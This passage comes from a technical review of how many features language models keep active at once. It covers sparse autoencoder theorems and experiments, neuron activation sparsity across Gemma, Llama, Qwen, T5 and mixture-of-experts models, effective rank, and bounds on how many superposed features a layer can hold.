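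Their Theorem 1 also assumes that every combination of k features occurs and that the features' strengths vary freely. Under these conditions, no other dictionary that meets the same independence requirement can describe every activation exactly with fewer than k active entries. A dictionary of the same size and with the same k must be the original list in a different order. A smaller dictionary must use at least 2k entries on some input. They call the maximum number of entries active on any input the description length, so it is measured in entries rather than bits.

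If k is 200, an exact dictionary with even one entry fewer than m needs at least 400 active entries on some input. For randomly chosen directions, the proven bound grows with the number of missing entries. At a width of 4,096, a dictionary a quarter smaller than m needs more than 1,000 active entries.

Any k features span a k-dimensional space, and finitely many lower-dimensional spaces cannot cover the inputs in it. Some single set of k′ entries in the rival dictionary must therefore span the whole space, so k′ is at least k. For the second part of the proof, Peng and colleagues link each feature to the rival entries needed to build its direction. Any group of up to k features uses at most k′ entries in total. They show that if k′ were less than 2k, every feature could be matched with a different entry, so the rival dictionary would have at least m entries.

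Under the theorem, a composite latent for "A and B" can replace separate latents for A and B if A and B always have the same strength. If their strengths vary independently, the composite fails because a single direction can reproduce only one ratio between them. So the number of active features is well defined to the extent that features vary independently in a real model.

That condition is hard to meet, because a word in a sentence is seldom both a noun and a verb, and most combinations of 200 features will never occur in any text. A second theorem has weaker requirements, one of which is that, for any two features, each must appear without the other at least some minimum share of the time. It covers dictionaries that are too small and only approximately correct, and it guarantees that they recover the most common features first if their limit on active latents equals k.

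The guarantee is weak. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-1.6}$, making the dictionary 256 times larger guarantees recovery of only about 8 times as many features. In simulations with eight active features, autoencoders recovered far more than the theorem guarantees. They also tolerated some error in the limit, but when it was much too low, fewer latents kept the same pattern of activity from one dictionary size to the next.

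### Tests on dictionaries of different sizes

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two models that turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts. They allowed 32 active latents in the smallest autoencoders, 64 in the middle ones and 128 in the two largest.

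If small dictionaries recover real features, those features should reappear in every larger dictionary. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionary had a match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in all five larger dictionaries. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal components, the directions of greatest variance, the figure was mostly zero and never above 15%.

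They also tracked a general feature as the dictionary grew. With 512 latents, one latent for words that begin with "a" fired on 96% of the test words that begin with "ab". With 2,048 latents, the nearest equivalent fired on only 24% of them, because a separate latent for "ab" fired instead. With 131,072 latents, the general latent fired on 95% of them, alongside the specific one.

The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest. This agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that too low a limit makes an autoencoder merge features it would otherwise separate. By the same reasoning, Peng and colleagues predict that the penalty in Anthropic's autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet was too strong, because latents for related places in San Francisco had similar directions. But the model itself could represent related places with similar directions,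 so this similarity doesn't measure how many features are active in Claude.

The tests suggest that autoencoders find something stable, but they did not estimate k, because the limits of 32, 64 and 128 were a schedule fixed in advance. Each vector also represents a whole text, and the results may differ for the residual stream at a single token, which Peng and colleagues name as the natural next test.

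### Circles and other curved features

Features with several dimensions are harder to fit into this theory. A circle centred on zero contradicts the postulate, because opposite points on the circle add up to zero, and under the postulate positive amounts of 2k or fewer features cannot cancel. An off-centre circle can fit, for instance as three features that are always active with varying strengths, though Michaud and colleagues would count the same circle as one feature.

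Peng and colleagues reply that features with single directions can produce curved shapes if they tend to be active together. They picked twelve latents related to months from their largest Gemini dictionary and gave the model every date in the year. The twelve latents' values, without their directions, were enough to recover the curved arrangement of the dates. But an autoencoder that had cut one circular feature into twelve arcs would probably produce much the same result, so the experiment does not favour either account.

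Curved features matter more if they take up much of a dictionary, as in the simulation by Michaud and colleagues. In their model, this happens when the error on a curved feature falls more slowly with the number of latents representing it than feature frequency falls with rank. c_dec would then be a poor guide as well, because neighbouring latents on the same curve have very similar directions whatever the L0.

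### Latents that differ between training runs

Autoencoders trained on the same activations learn partly different latents even if only the random seed differs, which casts some doubt on the idea that a model has one true list of features. Peng and colleagues measured this for gemini-embedding-2 by retraining three of their autoencoders with another seed and, separately, with 128 active latents. The table shows how many latents had a match at a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more.

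| Dictionary size | Active latents | Matched with another seed | Matched with 128 active latents | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 92% | 76% | 59% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 87% | 72% | 73% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 55% | 50% | 48% |

In the 32,768-latent dictionary, almost half of the latents had no match after a change of seed. Doubling the number of active latents from 64 to 128 changed the dictionary only slightly more. At this size, then, the directions alone are little help in deciding which number is closer to correct.

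This instability affects the estimated number of active features less than it affects which features are found. Most of the latents active on a typical input are common ones, which are more stable. For the dictionaries with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, latents that reappeared in every larger dictionary were randomly paired with latents that did not. The one that reappeared was more common in 80% to 92% of pairs. Two autoencoders could therefore differ in thousands of rare latents and still give similar estimates of the average number active at once.

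## Neuron activity and effective rank in larger models

Estimating the number of active features with sparse autoencoders requires training many autoencoders for each model, and the careful attempts so far cover only small models. Counting active neurons takes much less compute. Each neuron in an MLP computes a weighted sum of the layer's input, applies a nonlinear function and adds a fixed vector to the output in proportion to the result. With a ReLU, many results are exactly zero, so the active neurons are those with nonzero results. Several groups have counted them, mostly because skipping the zeros makes a model faster. They found that layers with more neurons usually have more of them active, but that the number does not clearly rise with capability when the layers stay the same size.

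### Percentages and counts in T5

*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2023) studied T5, a Google language model with an encoder and a decoder. Each MLP layer in T5-Base has 3,072 neurons. About half were active before training, since random weights give positive and negative sums equally often. After training, an average of 2.7% were active, or about 83 neurons. The densest layer averaged 12.0% (369 neurons) and the sparsest 1.1% (34).

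They then varied the number of neurons per layer and the number of layers separately. With more neurons per layer, the percentage of neurons active in each layer fell, but the number active rose. Adding more layers of the same size tended to lower both. In many middle layers of a 32-layer model, less than 1% of neurons were active. So a larger T5 can have more or fewer active neurons per layer, depending on how it is enlarged.

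Li and colleagues also trained T5 models that keep only the K largest activations in each MLP layer. Setting K to 64 was enough to closely match ordinary T5. The largest of these models, with 3 billion parameters, lost only about 0.3% with K set to 128, which is not many more neurons than T5-Base uses on average without a cap.

It would be tempting to conclude that few neurons are active because a text expresses few concepts. But vision transformers trained on random pixels, or on images with random labels, still had fewer than 10% of their neurons active in every layer. Part of the explanation seems to lie in how training starts. Suppose the output is a sum of neuron values $a_j$ times random vectors $v_j$ that have nothing to do with the target y. The average gradient of the squared error with respect to an active neuron is then

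$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial}{\partial a_i}\,\tfrac12\Big\|\sum_j a_j v_j - y\Big\|^2\right] = a_i\,\mathbb{E}\|v_i\|^2 > 0$$

At the start of training, an active neuron adds noise, so gradient descent reduces its activation regardless of the data. This argument no longer holds once the vectors have adapted to the targets.

### Gemma, Llama and Qwen

Most current models use smooth functions such as SiLU or GELU instead of ReLU, and these almost never output exactly zero. Their MLPs are also gated, so each neuron's value is the product of two weighted sums, one of which first passes through the smooth function. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* therefore measures how many neurons a model can do without.

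The method, called top-p, keeps the largest entries of a vector until their absolute values add up to a fraction p of the total, and sets the rest to zero. If the entries are 5, 3, 1, 0.6 and 0.4 and p is 0.8, it keeps the first two and zeroes the other three, so the sparsity is 60%. Lowering p zeroes more neurons and eventually reduces the model's accuracy. Critical sparsity is the highest sparsity at which the model still has at least 99% of its original accuracy, here averaged over nine question-answering and text-completion tasks.

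The paper reports critical sparsity as a percentage, so multiplying the remaining percentage by the number of neurons in a layer gives the number of neurons the model needs. The table shows this number for the products of the two weighted sums, where the models tolerated the most sparsity.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Critical sparsity, pretrained | Neurons needed | Critical sparsity, instruction-tuned | Neurons needed |
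|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 50.2% | 3,440 | 50.0% | 3,460 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10,240 | 58.6% | 4,240 | 62.8% | 3,810 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15,360 | 69.5% | 4,690 | 78.8% | 3,260 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 74.1% | 5,570 | 84.1% | 3,430 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,192 | 44.4% | 4,550 | 45.0% | 4,500 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8,192 | 49.6% | 4,130 | 58.1% | 3,430 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14,336 | 51.9% | 6,900 | 62.0% | 5,450 |
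| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 4,864 | 46.5% | 2,600 | 43.9% | 2,730 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8,960 | 50.5% | 4,440 | 52.9% | 4,220 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 11,008 | 71.2% | 3,170 | 59.8% | 4,430 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18,944 | 61.0% | 7,390 | 60.0% | 7,590 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13,824 | 71.7% | 3,920 | 69.4% | 4,240 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 27,648 | 65.7% | 9,490 | 68.8% | 8,630 |

In the pretrained Gemma models, the number of neurons needed rises by 62% from the smallest to the largest, while layer size triples. In the instruction-tuned versions, the number of neurons hardly changes. Among the Qwen models, it mostly follows layer size. Qwen2.5 14B has smaller layers than the 7B model and needs only about half as many neurons per layer. The two smaller Llama models, 1B and 3B, have layers of the same size, but the 3B model needs fewer neurons.

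These figures are fairly noisy, because one percentage point of critical sparsity is 215 neurons in Gemma 3 27B and critical sparsity varied a lot between tasks. The figures also depend on where the pruning rule applies. If it prunes the gate values before the multiplication, the number of neurons needed in Gemma roughly doubles from 1B to 27B in the pretrained models (5,330 to 10,100) and rises by 29% in the instruction-tuned ones (5,310 to 6,850).

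A neuron can also be active without being needed. A larger model might tolerate more pruning because it has more backups for each piece of information, or because the nine short tasks use a smaller share of the information it stores. In either case, the pruned neurons could have carried features.

*BitSparse* (2026) instead counts neurons whose output is exactly zero, in two models that use a squared ReLU. About 18% of neurons were active in a 162-million-parameter transformer and 7.3% in Nemotron-H 8B. The larger model therefore has more active neurons per layer if its layers have more than about 2.5 times as many neurons. This difference can't be attributed to size, though, because the architectures are too different. Nemotron-H combines attention with another kind of layer called Mamba.

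### A fraction that barely changes with size

Luo, Song and colleagues (*Sparsing Law*, 2025) trained their own models so that they could keep the shape constant. They ignored the neurons that contributed least to each layer's output, increasing the number ignored until the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) had risen by 1%. They measured the fraction of neurons that remained throughout training and extrapolated it to unlimited training data.

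| Parameters | Active with ReLU | Active with SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 6.1% | 40.9% |
| 0.2 billion | 6.7% | 39.0% |
| 0.4 billion | 6.9% | 38.5% |
| 0.8 billion | 7.2% | 38.3% |
| 1.2 billion | 7.8% | 38.2% |
| 2.4 billion | 6.5% | |

Luo and colleagues conclude that the limit depends only weakly on scale. This is compatible with the other two papers because a constant fraction of a larger layer is a larger count. Parameter count grows with depth times the square of width, so if depth and width grow together, a model with twelve times as many parameters is about 2.3 times as wide. From 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, the number of active neurons per layer should therefore roughly triple with ReLU and double with SiLU.

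The papers still disagree about the fraction. Differences in shape explain some of the disagreement for T5. When Luo and colleagues varied the shape of a 0.1-billion-parameter ReLU model, the deeper and narrower versions had a smaller fraction active, which fits the result for deeper T5 models. Shape doesn't explain the Gemma result, because the larger Gemma models are wider relative to their depth and yet need a smaller fraction. Model size may matter more above 2.4 billion parameters, the largest size Luo and colleagues tested. The choice of test may also matter, because perplexity depends on the probabilities at every token, whereas a model can lose some precision in its probabilities and still choose the right answer to a question.

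Luo and colleagues' explanation for the constant fraction of active neurons makes it harder to use neuron counts as evidence about features. They found that the distribution of neuron firing rates was similar across model sizes, except in the first and last layers. Most of the 71,549 tokens they checked also activated a similar fraction of neurons in every model. They infer that neurons specialise in similar proportions at every scale, so a function that takes up 1% of a small layer also takes up 1% of a large one. If so, a larger model has more active neurons because it uses more neurons for each function, and it need not have more functions active.

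### More capability with layers of the same size

Following a single model through training helps separate capability from layer size. Luo and colleagues found that the fraction of active neurons falls during training in ReLU models and rises in SiLU models. According to their fitted curves, between 10 and 100 billion training tokens, this fraction falls from 9.8% to 9.2% in the 1.2-billion-parameter model with ReLU and rises from 32% to 38% with SiLU. Both versions improve at about the same rate and finish with similar scores, so the direction of the trend can't be a good indicator of capability.

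*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) has the best-controlled comparison of model sizes. All its models have a width of 2,048 and 5,632 neurons in each MLP layer, and they differ only in the number of layers and the amount of training. The models use ReLU and were trained with a small L1 penalty on the neurons' values, like those used in sparse autoencoders. From 0.5 to 2 billion parameters, average accuracy on seven tasks rose from 40.4% to 48.8%, while the average number of active neurons per layer fell from 39 to 24.

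The sparsity penalty probably didn't cause the fall in active neurons per layer. It averages over layers, so it has a weaker effect on each layer of the deeper model. The 2-billion model must have at least four times as many layers as the 0.5-billion one, so its total number of active neurons more than doubled. It may do more computation per token but spread it over more layers. The per-layer count is the relevant one for interference, but it misses features from earlier layers that remain in the residual stream.

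Comparing the pretrained models in the table with their instruction-tuned versions also holds layer size constant. Instruction tuning reduces the number of neurons needed by 38% in Gemma 3 27B, and all three Llama models also need fewer. The paper describes the difference between pretrained and tuned models as consistent across architectures, but four of the six Qwen models need more neurons after tuning. Even where the number falls, tuning may simply have made the models more confident in their answers, so that they can lose more neurons before an answer changes.

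The same paper compared two versions of Qwen3-4B, one tuned to follow instructions and one tuned to reason at length before answering. The reasoning version tolerated slightly more sparsity on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and moderate sparsity slightly improved its score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. It did worse on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, because pruning lengthened its answers past the output limit. These results show no sign that reasoning requires more active neurons per token.

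None of these comparisons shows that more capable models reliably have more active neurons when layer size is held fixed. How much this counts against growth in k depends on how neurons relate to features.

### From neurons to features

Suppose a layer has N neurons and each active feature switches on r of them, chosen at random. If k features are active, the expected number of active neurons is

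$$N\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{r}{N}\right)^{k}\right)$$

If there are 10,000 neurons and each feature uses 50 of them, 100 active features give about 3,940 active neurons. Doubling the number of active features to 200 raises the neuron count by only 61%, to about 6,330, because features increasingly share neurons. If each feature uses 25 neurons instead of 50, 200 active features give about 3,940 active neurons again. So the number of active neurons can stay the same while the number of active features doubles, provided that each feature uses half as many neurons.

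Real models differ a great deal in how many neurons they use for the same performance. Cetin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in several ways:

| Training | Active neurons per layer | Prediction loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no penalty | 911 | 2.255 | 46.4% |
| ReLU, penalty introduced gradually | 108 | 2.293 | 45.9% |
| ReLU, penalty from the start | 29 | 2.297 | 46.2% |
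| SiLU, no penalty | 5,632 | 2.240 | 47.1% |

The SiLU figure is every neuron in the layer. Among the ReLU models, the count varies by a factor of 31 while the loss varies by 2%. The first model is unlikely to have 31 times as many features active as the third. More likely, the penalty makes the model use fewer neurons for each feature or drop weak activations that had little effect. The penalty also left more than 30% of the neurons permanently inactive, with no visible effect on accuracy.

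Neuron counts are more informative within one model, where the neurons and the training are the same for every token. In the penalised 1.5-billion model, the tokens with the fewest active neurons were mostly pieces of web addresses, such as "nih" and "gov", and the beginnings of contractions, such as "doesn", after which the next token is easy to predict. Words like "Vermont", "Greeks" and "formaldehyde" had the most. The highest counts were often more than ten times the layer's average. This fits the idea that the active count depends on content, since a token with more to represent would plausibly activate more neurons.

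The same model had by far the most active neurons on the first tokens of a text, and fewer as the text went on. Gao and colleagues' results suggested the opposite for the residual stream, where later tokens were harder to reconstruct with their autoencoders. The two results are compatible if an MLP adds less once attention can supply context from earlier tokens, while the residual stream also holds that context.

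### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent large models replace each MLP with a set of smaller ones, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses 8 at a time, so at most 6.25% of a layer's neurons can be active. In OLMoE, a smaller model with 64 experts, the limit is 12.5%. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* reports that each selected expert, like an ordinary MLP, can also do without a substantial share of its neurons. This share was larger in the Qwen model.

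With this design, a developer can add experts without increasing the number in use. The layer then has more neurons, and presumably room for more features, but the number of active neurons stays the same, so the active fraction falls. This does not hold k constant in the residual stream, because the selected experts can add new features to those from earlier layers.

Experts also seem to need fewer neurons per feature, which means a lower r in the formula above. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) trained classifiers to detect concepts from a chosen number of neurons. In experts, the best single neuron was often nearly as good as a larger group, while single neurons in ordinary MLPs did much worse. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) similarly found that neurons were more likely to represent a single feature in models that used a smaller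 share of their experts at once. A mixture-of-experts model could therefore have fewer active neurons than an ordinary model but just as many active features.

### Effective rank

Some researchers measure how many directions a layer's activity occupies instead of counting individual neurons. They collect the activations for many tokens in a matrix and compute its singular values, which measure how strongly the activity extends along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of each singular value's share of their sum, the same formula that Bereska and colleagues used for F. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* divides the effective rank by the dimension of the activation vector and finds that this ratio falls with model size in Gemma and Llama. The paper plots only the ratio. Gemma's MLP layers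 are 3.1 times as wide at 27B as at 1B, so the effective rank itself falls only if the ratio drops below about a third of its 1B value.

The paper also computes the rank separately for each batch of text, and the rank can't exceed the number of tokens in the batch. With 2,000 tokens, for example, the rank could be at most 29% of the dimension in the smallest Gemma model and 9% in the largest. If the batches were that small, their size would explain some of the decline.

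Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, report undivided ranks for small Llama-style models that they trained from scratch. They compute two ranks from the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix, which measure variance along each direction. The soft rank is the exponential of the entropy, as above. The hard rank is $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the i-th eigenvalue's share of the total, and it mostly reflects the few strongest directions. Their models with 130 million and 250 million parameters have the same width, 768, so one can compare them at the same number of neurons per layer.

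| Neurons per layer | Soft rank, 130M | Soft rank, 250M | Hard rank, 130M | Hard rank, 250M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 135 | 221 | 14 | 20 |
| 2,051 | 525 | 514 | 32 | 26 |
| 3,072 | 582 | 717 | 25 | 29 |
| 4,608 | 964 | 764 | 31 | 23 |
| 6,144 | 1,257 | 1,777 | 53 | 80 |

The soft rank grows almost in proportion to the number of neurons, with fitted exponents between 0.87 and 1.07 for the three model sizes tested. The hard rank grows more slowly, with exponents of 0.41 to 0.60, and for two of the three sizes the uncertainty range includes no growth. Jha and Reagen interpret this to mean that widening a layer mainly adds directions with little variance. The effect of model size at a fixed number of neurons is much less clear. The 250M model had the higher soft rank at five of the eight layer sizes tested and the lower at the other three, and the same was true of the hard rank.

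The optimizer may also matter. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) fits the growth of both ranks separately for four optimizers and attributes differences in scaling to the optimizer. Models from different developers could therefore differ in effective rank for reasons unrelated to size or capability.

Effective rank, like F, describes a whole sample of text, so it is closer to a measure of the total number of features than of the number active at once. It can't exceed the number of neurons, so under superposition it would underestimate the total. The growth in soft rank suggests that larger layers represent more things across all texts, many of them faint or rare, but k could stay the same.

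## How the active count limits the number of features a layer can hold

The more features are active at a token, the fewer a layer of a given width can store in total. This limit depends on how later layers read the features, and on whether they must read them correctly for every possible combination of features or only for typical ones.

### Noise from the other active features

When a later layer reads a feature with a dot product, each of the other active features adds interference in proportion to its overlap with that feature. For random directions of length 1, the squared overlap averages 1/d, and the overlap is positive as often as it is negative. If k features are active, each with strength 1, their errors partly cancel and the total has a typical size of

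$$\sqrt{k/d}$$

Llama-3 70B has a width of 8,192. At that width, with 100 active features, the typical error in a feature's reading is 0.11. A neuron could detect a feature by firing when its reading is above 0.5. An absent feature would trigger the neuron only if the error were more than 4.5 times its typical size, which has a probability of about 3 in a million. If the layer stores a million features, there will be about three false alarms per token. With 300 active features, the typical error rises to 0.19, and there will be about 4,500 false alarms per token.

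Training could find better directions than random ones, but it can hardly reduce the average overlap. For any m directions of length 1,

$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\geq\; \frac{m(m-d)}{d}$$

Shi and colleagues give this bound, which holds because the matrix of overlaps has at most d nonzero eigenvalues. For a million features in 8,192 dimensions, the average squared overlap can be at most 0.8% below 1/d. Training can still affect which pairs overlap, by giving nearly perpendicular directions to features that often occur together and letting features that rarely occur together overlap.

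### How many features fit in the typical case

*Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how wide a layer must be for a threshold to identify every feature correctly. The calculation assumes random feature directions, equal strengths and a randomly chosen set of k active features.

The result is fairly easy to derive roughly. Among N readings with normally distributed noise, the largest error is about √(2 ln N) times the typical one. The highest reading of an absent feature is therefore about √(k/d) · √(2 ln(m−k)), and the lowest reading of an active feature is about 1 − √(k/d) · √(2 ln k). A threshold can separate the two groups if the first number is smaller than the second, which requires

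$$d > k\left(\sqrt{2\ln k} + \sqrt{2\ln(m-k)}\right)^2$$

Li and colleagues prove that when k and m/k are large, a layer slightly wider than this limit almost always gets every feature right, while a slightly narrower one almost always gets at least one wrong.

If m is so large that the first square root hardly matters, the condition becomes d > 2k ln m, so the capacity is

$$m \approx e^{d/2k}$$

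Capacity is exponential in d/k. The constant 2 is correct in the limit, but the approximation needs d to be much larger than k ln k, and it is poor at realistic sizes. With d = 8,192 and k = 100, d is 18 times k ln k, yet the square root that the approximation drops is still a third of the total. Because capacity is exponential, dropping the square root causes an enormous error in the capacity estimate.

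The full formula has a smaller problem in the other direction, because √(2 ln N) overstates the largest error when N is only a few hundred. For finite sizes, Li and colleagues use exact quantiles of the normal distribution. The last column of the table also uses exact quantiles, and gives the number of features at which a token has on average one missed feature and one false alarm.

| Active features, k | Typical error | Capacity from $e^{d/2k}$ | Capacity from the full formula | Capacity from exact quantiles |
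|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.08 | 4 × 10³⁵ | 5 × 10²¹ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 100 | 0.11 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 70 million | 110 billion |
| 150 | 0.14 | 7 × 10¹¹ | 7,700 | 2 million |
| 200 | 0.16 | 800 million | 340 | 15,000 |
| 300 | 0.19 | 850,000 | 306 | 470 |

A layer of this width could still store 850,000 features with 300 active at once according to the simple approximation, but only about 470 according to the exact quantiles. That is far fewer than the 8,192 it could store by giving each feature a perpendicular direction. Once a little over 200 features are active, random overlapping directions no longer store more features than perpendicular ones.

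These limits are strict because they allow almost no errors on a token, and a model can probably tolerate a few. With 200 active features out of a million and a threshold of 0.7, the layer would on average miss five or six active features and wrongly detect about four inactive ones. So the same layer can store about 15,000 features if nearly every reading has to be right, or a million if an error rate of a few percent is acceptable.

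Comparing the number of false alarms with k is more informative than reporting the share of readings that are wrong. Li and colleagues show that this share goes to zero whenever d/k grows, no matter how many features there are. In one of their cases, a layer that detected pairs of features made at least one error on 85% of inputs, but the expected share of wrong outputs was below 10⁻²¹ because nearly all the outputs were for absent pairs, which are easy to get right.

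### Better decoders

A threshold treats each feature separately. A decoder that considers all the features together can recover more of them from the same vector. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* restates the classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse lists from few measurements. With suitable directions, a width of order

$$k \log(m/k)$$

is enough to recover every combination of up to k features exactly. The decoder looks at all the lists of strengths that would produce the observed vector and picks the one with the smallest total absolute strength.

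The form of the bound makes sense if one counts the possible sets of active features. There are roughly (m/k)^k ways to choose k features out of m, so it takes about k log₂(m/k) bits to specify which ones are active. For 100 features out of a million, that is about 1,300 bits. If each dimension can carry a fixed number of bits, the layer's width has to grow in proportion to k log₂(m/k).

For typical combinations of features with positive strengths, Li and colleagues found that reading the features by optimisation requires a width of about 2k ln(m/k), where m is the total number of features, k is the number active, and m is much larger than k. By that formula, a layer of width 8,192 with 300 active features could store about 250 million features, compared with 470 if they are read with thresholds. But neither a neuron nor the one-pass encoder of an ordinary sparse autoencoder can carry out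 this kind of optimisation. A vector can therefore contain enough information to identify its active features even though the next layer can't read them reliably.

### When every combination has to work

A typical set of active features produces noise of √(k/d), but some sets produce much more. Among a million random directions in 8,192 dimensions, the hundred that overlap most with a given feature have an average overlap of about 0.044 with it. If those hundred are all active, the feature's reading is about 4.4 even though it is absent, while a feature that is present normally has a reading of about 1.

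Garg and colleagues ask how wide a layer must be if fixed linear readouts have to recover every feature to within an error ε, for every combination of up to k features with strengths between −1 and 1. They prove that a width of order k² log m is enough, and that a width of order

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}$$

is necessary. The requirement is therefore almost quadratic in k, while compressed sensing needs a width only linear in k.

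The proof that k² log m is enough uses random directions. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, then k active features can't add up to an error above ε, even if they all push the same way. For directions whose entries are randomly +1/√d or −1/√d, the probability that a given pair overlaps by more than μ is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). There are about m²/2 pairs. Setting μ = ε/k and making the expected number of bad pairs less than one gives a width of about

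$$\frac{4k^2 \ln m}{\epsilon^2}$$

With k = 100, a million features and ε = ½, this comes to 2.2 million dimensions. The constant in the proof wasn't chosen to be as small as possible, but 2.2 million is so far above the width of any language model that this guarantee can't apply to real models.

The lower bound is harder, partly because a model can write a feature in one direction and read it along another. Let $a_j$ be the direction of feature j and $b_i$ the direction used to read feature i. Features i and j can have similar directions and still be perfectly readable, as long as $b_i$ is perpendicular to $a_j$ and $b_j$ is perpendicular to $a_i$. Showing that some feature directions must overlap is therefore not enough to prove the bound.

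Garg and colleagues consider the table of all products $b_i \cdot a_j$. The table has rank at most d, and its diagonal entries must be close to 1 because each readout has to detect its own feature. Noga Alon proved that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. So if d is too small, any group of m/(4k+1) features must contain a pair in which one feature disturbs the reading of the other by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that such pairs are common enough for at least 2k features to disturb the same readout by that much. At least k of these disturbances must have the same sign. When those k features are active together, the error exceeds ε, which contradicts the assumption that the readouts always work.

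A neuron's bias and activation function don't help much, because when features are either present or absent and k is below √m, the same lower bound applies to a readout that only has to be on the correct side of a threshold.

| Decoder | Combinations that must work | Width |
|---|---|---|
| threshold for each feature | typical ones | about 2k ln m if k is small enough |
| sparse optimisation | all | order k log(m/k) is enough |
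| linear readout, with or without a threshold | all | order k² log m is enough; order (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary |

I think the typical case is the better guide to language models, because training minimises average error and most combinations of features never occur in text. The toy networks of Guo and colleagues support this. The width at which they began to represent every feature grew as k log(m/k), as in compressed sensing, although they read features with only a linear map and a ReLU. But the features in those experiments were independent. In language, related features tend to occur together and may also have similar directions, which would make the noise worse than in the random case unless training separates them.

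### How much growth in k a wider model can absorb

If more capable models have a higher k but are also wider, the added width can offset the effect of the higher k on capacity. In the worst-case linear bound, log m is roughly proportional to d/k², so capacity stays level if k grows as the square root of the width. In the typical case, log m is roughly proportional to d/k, so k can grow in proportion to the width. Between GPT-2 Small (d = 768) and a model of width 8,192, k could rise by a factor of about 3.3 in the worst case and 10.7 in the typical case without reducing capacity.

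The second figure again relies on the simple approximation. If k and d both rise tenfold, from 100 and 8,192 to 1,000 and 81,920, capacity calculated with the exact quantiles falls from 110 billion features to about 800 million. The noise in each reading stays the same, but with more active features, at least one is more likely to have an unusually low reading. If the model can tolerate a fixed percentage of missed active features and a number of false alarms proportional to k, this effect disappears and capacity grows in proportion to the width.

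At a constant width of 8,192, going from 100 to 150 active features reduces the strict capacity by a factor of about 50,000. The layer could still hold two million features, so whether the reduction would limit a model depends on how many features it needs.

### Computing with features

A layer also has to compute new features from the ones it stores, and this can require far more width than storing them. Micah Adler and Nir Shavit proved a limit of this kind in 2024, and Shi and colleagues explain it in their survey. The task is to compute a given list of ANDs on features that are either present or absent. Each AND is true if both features in its pair are present. If only a fixed number of features can be active, storing m′ such results takes a width of order log m′.

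Computing them takes much more, for a reason that has nothing to do with interference. The same architecture has to be able to produce the m′ results in any order, depending on its weights. There are m′! orders, so the weights must contain about m′ log m′ bits. A network with a fixed number of layers of width d has about d² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, m′ can be at most of order

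$$\frac{d^2}{\log d}$$

For a width of 8,192, the limit is about five million features, times an unspecified constant. Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to this limit, but only for inputs with at most two active features. The network size their design requires rises steeply with k, the number of active features.

The bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any list in the family, and a network for one specific task may need less. Still, it suggests that a layer can store many more features than it can compute when few are active. At a width of 8,192, the strict storage limit falls below five million at around 150 active features. Above that number, interference would limit the layer more than computation does, although the unknown constant makes the threshold very uncertain.

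Interference also makes the computation itself harder. Li and colleagues study a layer that detects every pair of active features by adding two readings and comparing the sum with a threshold. The threshold has to be below the sum of the two lowest readings of active features, but above the sum of the highest active reading and the highest absent one. The layer therefore has to allow for three unusual readings of active features instead of one, and the required width rises to

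$$k\left(3\sqrt{2\ln k} + \sqrt{2\ln(m-k)}\right)^2$$

If 100 out of a million features are active, a calculation with exact quantiles gives a required width of about 5,000 for reading the features and about 13,800 for detecting all pairs.

The results of computing on pairs of features also take up space in the residual stream. There are 4,950 pairs among 100 active features and 19,900 among 200. If a layer wrote a result for every pair, the next layer would receive thousands of active features at once. A real model has to be much more selective about what it computes, and this need grows roughly with the square of k, the number of active features.

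### Superposition as a cause of scaling laws

Language models' prediction loss falls approximately as a power law as they get larger. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* proposes that interference between features is an important reason. If a single feature is active, the squared error it causes in reading another feature is proportional to their squared overlap, which averages 1/d in a layer of width d. So the loss should halve when the width doubles.

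The paper tests this with toy networks given 1,000 features to store in 10 to 100 dimensions. It controls how many features each network stores by varying weight decay, a training term that shrinks weights. With strong decay, a network stores only about as many features as it has dimensions, and its loss depends on how common the omitted features are. With negative decay, which pushes each feature's direction towards length 1, the network stores nearly all the features in superposition. The loss is then roughly inversely proportional to the number of dimensions for a wide range of feature frequencies, but it falls faster as dimensions are added if a few features are much more common than the rest.

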